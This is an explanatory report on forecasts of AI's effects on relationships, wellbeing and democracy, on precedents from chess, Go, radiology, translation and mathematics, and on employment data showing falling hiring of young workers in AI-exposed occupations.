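In 2025, LEAP's panelists estimated what share of American adults would use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship. The share was then 6%. The median expert expected it to reach 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. The public expected 20% by 2040, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

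Most experts and most of the public also expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 68% of LEAP's experts, 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters held this view in spring 2026. The experts were more hopeful than the public about other abilities. About 73% of them expected people to become better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public, and 58% expected people to make better decisions, compared with 37% of the public.

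Even two groups this different may agree about relationships because both are drawing on the same experience of smartphones and social media, or the same news stories, so their agreement may not make the forecast more reliable. The question also has no agreed measure, so people could still be arguing in 2046 about who was right.

Gallup measures life satisfaction by asking people around the world to rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and the global average was 5.44 in 2025. LEAP's forecasters mostly expected an average of 5.5 to 5.6 in 2040, and no group's median was above 6.1 in any scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The same experts expected rapid progress to make a large difference to health. Their median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years with rapid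 progress and 85 with slow progress.

Many forecasters reasoned that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had moved the global average much. Their forecast is close to predicting no change. That prediction would have matched public concern about AI in 2025 better than the forecasters' predictions did, and it may prove right again. But a flat average can hide large changes in opposite directions, for example if one person gains ten healthy years and another loses the job that gave their life purpose.

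LEAP also asks panelists to rate AI's overall importance on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In spring 2026, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average forecast hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The scale measures only the size of AI's effects, so a panelist who expects AI to end poverty and one who expects it to end democracy could both choose level 9.

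### Democracy and regulation

Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the expected number of authoritarian states in the top ten stays at about two, China and Russia. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve surveillance, censorship and repression. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different argument, in which elections continue but voters lose their influence, a change that a count of authoritarian governments might miss.

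The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. People who had expected governments to intervene soon were right in substance, but the question remains open because both models had already been released.

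People with similar expectations about the economy can still want different policies. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the public's overall forecasts for growth and participation were within two percentage points of the economists'. Yet 57% of the public supported a government program guaranteeing everyone a job, compared with 14% of economists. The public was also more likely to support paying every adult $1,000 a month (48%, compared with 37% of economists). So an accurate forecast of AI's economic effects would not be enough to predict what voters will demand.

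### A dispute over one question

Many readers misunderstood the question behind LEAP's best-known early result. In 2025, the organizers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like those above and asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

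Critics pointed out that the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario, just as a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning. A panelist who sees no chance of rapid progress, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario, will answer 20%. The institute agreed and changed the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. One of the researchers defended asking about other panelists' choices because it lets the organizers reward accurate answers to a question that no official statistic settles.

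Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI songs as good as those from a major record label, and that panelists who expected less had no other option. The researcher replied that "best match" covers slower worlds too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Either way, the slow scenario still includes AI, so comparing it with the rapid scenario, as Karger and colleagues did to estimate the 10 million lost workers, leaves out any effects AI has in both.

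Karger and colleagues instead asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel, so their 14% is a probability. But they also showed respondents LEAP's earlier averages, which were 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. Their economists gave the moderate scenario 47%, and nobody can tell how many would have given a similar number without seeing LEAP's.

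The phrase "best match" also makes rapid progress sound more likely than a literal reading of the scenario would. In February 2026, LEAP's median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance of being the best match for 2030. That spring, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Together, these imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though that forecast allows nine more years and doesn't require robots. The answers conflict if "rapid" means that everything in the scenario has come true. They are easier to reconcile if it means any world closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one.

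### Smaller surveys

In *Being Human in 2035*, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked about 300 technology experts in early 2025 how AI would change people over the next decade. About 61% expected the change to be deep or revolutionary. The experts were mostly hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity, and mostly worried about nine other traits, including empathy and mental well-being. LEAP's panelists were similarly more optimistic about solving problems than about relationships. The center did not choose its experts at random, so its percentages describe only the people who replied.

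People's attitudes toward AI may depend partly on whether they believe it has feelings. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts about computers capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such computers are possible in principle, a 20% chance that they would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. These estimates may be high because many of the participants study digital minds, and people who consider the idea absurd seldom enter that field.

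METR, a research organization that measures AI's abilities, ran a pilot study in 2025 on what would happen if AI progress became three times as fast. The median AI expert gave this a 20% chance by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Participants thought such a speedup would make extreme social outcomes more likely, but the study had too few participants to show what experts in general believe.

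### When the forecasts can be scored

The first of Karger and colleagues' long-term forecasts can be checked in 2030, but most of the conditional ones will never be scored, because only one of the three scenarios can best match that year. If it is the moderate one, nobody will find out whether the economists were right about rapid progress. If AI then reaches the rapid scenario's abilities in 2035, their forecasts for that scenario still won't quite apply, because firms, workers and governments will have had five more years to prepare.

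## What happened in fields where machines already match people

Machines outplayed people at chess in 1997, so we can already see how people react when that happens. Machines have since reached human level in Go, in parts of radiologists' and translators' work, and in proving theorems.

### Chess

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. It took about 40 years. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could calculate 200 million moves a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. According to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), top players admitted by the early 2000s that they could not beat the best programs running on an ordinary PC.

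In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a chess program able to beat anyone would have general intelligence and might find chess boring. Deep Blue could only play chess. After it won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. People kept playing chess, though it lost some of its standing as proof of a powerful mind.

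Chess.com reached 100 million members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These figures count accounts, many of them inactive, but they reflect a real boom. It began in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home and Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy. Computers also helped, because broadcasts now show a program's running estimate of who is winning, which lets beginners follow a grandmaster's game. Someone who predicted in 1997 that people would keep playing chess was right, but could not have foreseen a television series 23 years later.

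The boom did not raise the prize money for the world chess title. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, while the 2024 championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million, about a third as much after inflation. Some players now earn more from streaming their games than from tournaments.

Chess players also got better. Bilalić and colleagues compared the moves that the top 20 players and other strong players made from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of modern programs. The quality of play rose fairly steadily, with no sudden jump after Deep Blue or after a new type of program arrived in the late 2010s. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, probably because they had better access to computers and to records of past games.

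### Go

In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need ten more years to beat the best players. Two years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, by four games to one.

Lee submitted his retirement letter in November 2019, after a 24-year career (American Go E-Journal, 2019). He explained that even if he became the best human player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). Kasparov, by contrast, played for another eight years after losing to Deep Blue and still held the top ranking when he retired in 2005. Someone using chess as a guide in 2016 could have predicted that Go tournaments would continue and that players would learn from the machines, but not that Lee would quit.

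In later interviews, Lee describes a loss of meaning more than a loss of income. He said that defeat had felt like his "entire world was collapsing", according to The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). In Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he says that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but that much of this awe disappeared after AI arrived. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2026 that he had learned Go as an art and that it had since become a "mind sport", as quoted on the computer chess forum TalkChess. He said that copying moves from an answer key isn't art.

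His complaint about copying can be checked against records of professional games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the program KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's choice. They also recorded how early each game departed from every earlier game in their data.

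The quality of moves in Go barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from precedent earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar ones, other things being equal. Afterward, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

Memorizing the program's moves cannot explain all of the improvement. About 60% of players' moves differed from KataGo's move, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommended sequence, when memorization would no longer help.

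A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but a separate study by Shin's group, described by Bilalić and colleagues, had a comparison group. Players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while Korean players doing military service, who had no access, did not. However, KataGo rated the moves, so "better" means rated higher by the kind of program the players were studying.

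The change looks smaller over a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analyzed the openings of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of first and second moves shifted abruptly in 2018, then returned to its usual pace of change within a few years. Japanese players in the 1930s had changed the opening far more without machines. Programs that learned Go without seeing a human game also found many of the openings people already used. The two studies are compatible, since players can keep the same first two moves and still try something new on the tenth.

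Anyone can download the programs, but they have not made players more equal. Lee said in July 2026 that the best players had made better use of AI and pulled further ahead (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). Top prize money has hardly changed. Lee won about 1.41 billion won in 2014, a Korean record until Shin Jin-seo won 1.44 billion in 2022.

There is less evidence about the popularity of Go than about that of chess. Beheim writes that more people play Go than ever, but the data come from a collection of high-level games, which is weak evidence about amateurs. Leisure surveys in Japan had shown the number of players falling for decades before AlphaGo. Go had no equivalent of *The Queen's Gambit*, so its popularity changed quite differently from that of chess, even though the games and the machines that play them are similar.

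### Radiology

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The following year, a Stanford program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. This was human-level performance on only one of the hundreds of conditions a radiologist looks for.

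American hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Their average pay was 48% higher than in 2015, or about a tenth higher after inflation. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

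Reading images takes up only about 36% of a radiologist's time, according to one study that Mousa cites. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients, supervise scans and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. These tasks remain bottlenecks even when reading gets faster. Demand for scans has also grown. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read scans faster and doctors ordered more of them.

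Much better evidence on image-reading itself came from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* Half the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

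In a trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Interim results had already shown 44% fewer readings. A human still looked at every mammogram, so the trial did not test AI alone.

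A clinic could use the time saved to employ fewer radiologists or to shorten its waiting list. Where radiologists are scarce, it is more likely to shorten the list, at least at first. Hinton was wrong mostly about factors other than reading images, and knowing more about AI would not have corrected that error.

### Translation

In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. The evaluators judged the sentences one at a time. Later that year, Samuel Läubli and colleagues showed professional translators whole documents, and the translators preferred the human versions, because a text can contain inconsistencies that don't show in any single sentence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2011 that machines would reach human quality by 2029. Whether they reached it sooner depends on the language, the type of text and who is judging.

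Machine translation affected jobs before it matched human translators. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labor markets in the United States that differed in how much people used Google Translate between 2010 and 2023. Translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less for each additional percentage point of use. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that the country would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translation jobs. Employers in areas with heavier use also advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, Japanese or French.

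These are jobs that were never created. The total number of working interpreters and translators in the United States rose by 11% between 2020 and 2023, according to census figures that NPR reported, so a forecaster who watched only the total would have seen no sign of harm. The comparison could mislead if areas that adopted Google Translate differed in other ways, and it ends just as chatbots were becoming widespread.

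Total employment figures also don't show what happened to fees. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. The survey covered only members who chose to reply, and they may have been worse affected than those who didn't. Translators who wrote to the journalist Brian Merchant for *AI Killed My Job* (2025) said agencies had stopped asking them to translate texts and instead paid them a lower rate to correct machine translations, even when the corrections took as long as a fresh translation.

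Some clients still pay for fully human work. Courts and hospitals need interpreters who can be held responsible for mistakes, and some readers of novels care who translated them. But a company translating an instruction manual wants one that customers can follow, and it can easily switch to a cheaper agency. Such strong competition made it foreseeable that fees for routine work would fall, though perhaps not by how much.

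### Mathematics

Mathematicians have had only a few months to adjust. One measure of human-level performance in their field is First Proof, an independent test. Its second batch contained ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but never put online. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that for seven of the problems, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. All four systems were available to the public in May 2026.

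Far larger results followed. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. On October 6, it released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. But AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it for the October release, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

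In 2022, Lance Fortnow, the computer scientist who wrote that post, thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he never imagined that AI would find the proofs within five years, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

Nobody yet has useful figures on mathematicians' jobs or pay. Two days after the September announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 students and researchers at Berkeley that they might be entering a profession that would not exist. They responded with anger and frustration, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

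First-hand accounts show mixed feelings, sometimes in the same person. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in September that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. In October, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. In messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she calls the AI's method "alien craziness" and the paper impossible to read without AI help. She also imagines a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with ideas, which AI could check and carry out. Aaronson adds that she could feel vindicated, since she had never doubted that the conjecture was true.

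The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson rejects this complaint because anyone has always been free to attempt an open problem. These reactions come from a few people who chose to publish them, but they show that experts with similar training can respond to the same news with grief, excitement or indignation.

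The underlying disagreement is about what mathematics is for. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, says that its goals used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a method, which others then learned, taught and applied. Solving problems was therefore a good proxy for everything else mathematicians wanted. It no longer is, because AI can produce and check a proof without anyone learning the method. Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the theory that students learn. AI has greatly sped up the first two, and Tao expects "proof indigestion" at the other three.

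The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof must give people insight. The computer's check establishes that the theorem is true, so their objection is about what mathematicians should want from a proof.

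People have begun to explain some of these proofs. In November, Anthropic released a proof that a matrix's permanent is fundamentally harder to compute than its determinant, which has an almost identical formula. Fortnow explained what the proof meant in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A talk at Cambridge on the Riemann proof nearly overfilled the lecture theater, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

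Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians must now decide openly what they value. If someone invented alchemy, the price of gold would collapse, and nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when they lowered their valuations. Proofs can likewise lose value once they are easy to produce, while people still value the insight, sport or pleasure of doing mathematics. Braverman considers "What will happen to the field?" the wrong question because it treats mathematicians as spectators of something they can partly choose.

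### Who wanted the person and who wanted the result

Chess fans watch Magnus Carlsen even though a phone could beat him, but few people would pay extra for a human-written instruction manual. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen drew this distinction in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966). They observed that someone buying a typewriter does not care how much labor went into it, whereas a concert audience is paying for the labor itself. They were explaining why the performing arts struggle to cut costs, not predicting the effects of AI. None of the forecasts by Simon, Hofstadter, Coulom, Hinton or Kurzweil relied on the distinction.

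| Field | What people mainly pay for | Human part that remains | Work since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A contest between people | The players | Many more online players, smaller top prize |
| Go | A contest between people | The players | Tournaments continue, top prize money flat |
| Radiology | A correct diagnosis | Consultation and legal responsibility | More training places, higher pay |
| Translation | Usually a usable text | Correction and high-stakes work | Slower job growth, lower fees for many |
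| Mathematics | Disputed | Explanation and choice of problems | Too early to measure |

The distinction helps explain why chess survived, but it would have wrongly suggested that radiologists would lose work, since patients want a correct diagnosis and have no particular wish to watch someone make it. Radiologists prospered because machines could do only part of their job and the law required a doctor for the rest. Translators had less protection because clients can often accept a machine's draft with light correction. If machines could do all of a radiologist's work and the law allowed it, the distinction implies that the profession would shrink, while chess would be no worse off than now.

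Activities in which people want a human performance also don't always attract an audience. People hold world championships in mental arithmetic, but hardly anyone watches them. A forecaster in 1997 could not have used Baumol and Bowen's distinction to predict that chess, but not mental arithmetic, would become a popular spectacle.

Mathematics is harder still to classify, because mathematicians disagree about what they produce. William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly, not by filling a quota of theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, written months before the autumn proofs, the former mathematician Bessis (2026) draws on Thurston to argue that AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it". Bessis once announced a theorem on a conference slide without writing up the proof, and later realized that this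 had removed other people's incentive to write one, because the credit goes to whoever is first. A field that rewards being first has more to lose from AI than one that rewards explanation. Thurston's view was available 30 years ago, but it describes what mathematicians ought to value, and universities and prize committees may value something else.

Five fields are too few to establish a rule, and these five are well known partly because their stories are surprising. A list that included telephone operators or the clerks who did calculations by hand would make human work look less durable. Radiology and translation are also only partly automated, so they are better evidence of what happens as machines approach human-level performance than of what happens afterward.

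In every case, people still did most other work. Chess fans had wages to spend on subscriptions, and translators who lost clients could look for jobs in teaching or sales. If machines reached human level at most tasks within a few years, people might have more time for chess but less money to support those who play it for a living. Translators looking for another career would have to compete with machines there too.

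## What employment and usage data show

Since late 2022, employment has fallen among Americans in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, but not among older people in the same occupations. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied ADP's monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up the work. Bookkeepers and receptionists rank high, and construction workers rank low.

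Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

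Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into "automation", where the user hands over a task, and "augmentation", where the user works on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds typically grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for automation. Augmentation had no such link with young people's employment, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers in their forties.

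### What else changed after 2022

As soon as Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the first version of their paper in August 2025, critics objected that any of several other causes could have reduced the hiring of young office workers, according to Fortune (2026). The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, remote work may have made beginners harder to train, and recent graduates had missed months of normal schooling.

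To test each explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that were alike in that respect but differed in exposure to AI. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjusted for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
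| All three | 8 points, which could be due to chance |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this measure, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changed it. Education explains up to half, but the reason is unclear. Employers may want fewer graduates because of pandemic schooling, in which case adjusting for education correctly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if they want fewer because language models are good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. AI's true effect could be anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, or lower than both if other factors contribute to the gap.

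Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Young workers' employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, and this reversal was nearly complete when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If the fall were only a return to normal, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years.

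Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, the government's large national survey of households. The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it counts immigrants. There is therefore good evidence that young people have lost ground in office industries, but weak evidence that they have in the economy as a whole.

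Other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) argues that new data linking college majors to jobs and pay strengthen the case that AI is involved, but that the slump in technology hiring may also have contributed. This is consistent with a report described in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026), which found that AI is not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

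### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not anyone there uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's national statistics office in late 2024 to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

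Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who did not use chatbots. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay changed in the two groups. The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

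Among users at workplaces with chatbot policies, about 17% had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their pay grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' pay, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use as at those that did, which is hard to explain if chatbots were replacing young workers.

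This comparison could still miss an effect that reaches every employer. For example, two firms might each have hired ten graduates without AI. One hires eight because its chatbots do some of the work. The other has no chatbots but also hires eight, because its director expects to buy them next year and doesn't want to train people for jobs that may disappear. AI has removed four jobs, but a comparison of the two firms shows no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that anticipation would hide such an effect. They doubt that other spillovers are large, partly because almost no one who had not used a chatbot reported any effect on their earnings.

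### Jobs that nobody created

A team at Yale's Budget Lab studied the whole American labor market. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the occupations most at risk should have fallen. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, members of the team report that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

This is compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, that would be little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample. A measure of the occupational mix also cannot detect when a firm replaces a departing junior clerk with an older one.

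In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, published a less reassuring estimate with RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall of 1.5 million consists mostly of people who were never hired. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

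The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on the growth trend used for comparison. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the institute's own chief economist, found twice as many using data to early 2026. It used a slightly different set of industries and the trend from 2015 to 2019, which leaves out the financial crisis. Employment in those industries grew 1.9% a year in that period, and by early 2026 it was about 8% below the path this implied. Assuming growth of 1.4% a year would have reduced the gap from 3 million jobs to about 1.9 million.

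Levanon argues that the causes are not temporary, because the gap keeps widening instead of closing. This is weak evidence, since a gap measured against a growing trend widens whenever growth stays below the trend, whatever the reason. His better evidence is that employment is about 8% below trend in each of finance, information and business services. Overhiring by technology firms cannot explain that, because information accounts for less than a tenth of the missing jobs.

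Something other than AI must have stopped job growth in these industries at first, though AI may have helped to prevent a recovery. Employment peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, and few firms could have reorganized their work around it for a year or more.

White-collar industries have shrunk, yet employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4% in the ADP sample. Part of the difference is that some people in exposed occupations, such as hospital receptionists, work outside white-collar industries. The ADP sample also includes only firms that survived the whole period, and such firms tend to grow faster than average.

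### How to separate AI from other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones, which rules out causes that affect all young workers, such as a general slowdown in hiring. They also compare young and older people in the same occupation, which rules out causes that affect the whole occupation, such as falling demand for its services. Even together, these comparisons can't separate AI from other causes that particularly hurt beginners in office work, such as remote work and disrupted schooling.

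A general hiring slowdown can also create an employment gap between young workers in exposed occupations and those in other occupations. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, and people who need a degree start work later, so more of the 22- to 25-year-olds seeking these jobs are looking for their first one. A hiring freeze hurts them most. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against this explanation.

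Some researchers measure exposure using ratings of what models could do, and others use records of what people ask them to do. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report from Anthropic, combines the two and gives more weight to automated uses. The choice of measure affects which occupations count as exposed but does not seem to account for the payroll result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13% on each.

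The most convincing test would be an experiment in which a software company offered AI agents free to all firms in a randomly chosen half of a country's cities. Researchers could then follow hiring in every city for several years. They would have to randomize whole cities rather than individual firms, because a firm that adopts AI may take customers from one that doesn't. Even this would miss the effects of expectations about AI, since managers in both groups of cities read the same news.

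### Who uses AI, and for what

AI use is far more widespread than any measured effect on jobs. An August 2026 survey by the accounting firm PwC found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 32% use it often (Rike and Buchanan 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*). But generative AI assisted only 5.7% of American working hours in 2025, a figure that LEAP's experts had underestimated.

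Employers' policies make a large difference to how much people use chatbots. At Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote them, about 40% of workers in exposed occupations had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, provided a chatbot and trained people, the figures were 93% and 28%, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why their recorded hours did not change.

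AI companies' own records show what people use the models for. In Anthropic's first Economic Index report, published in early 2025, computing tasks such as writing and fixing software made up about 37% of conversations with Claude. Users delegated the task in 43% of conversations and worked on it with the model in the other 57%. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegated the task in 77% of their use, according to Anthropic's September 2025 report.

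These figures are more than a year old and cover one company's customers, and Claude itself did the sorting. Models can now work alone for much longer, so the share of delegated work has probably risen. That matters for jobs if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that young people's employment falls where people delegate work to AI.

### Students leaving computer science

Students have reacted faster than most employers. Undergraduate enrollment in American computer and information science programs fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Over two years, these programs have lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students, although overall undergraduate enrollment rose slightly.

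Someone who starts a degree in 2026 will look for work in about 2030, so the choice of degree depends on a forecast. Factors other than AI could also have influenced that choice. Students could see that technology firms had been cutting staff since 2022, and visa rules affect graduate programs, which enroll many foreign students.

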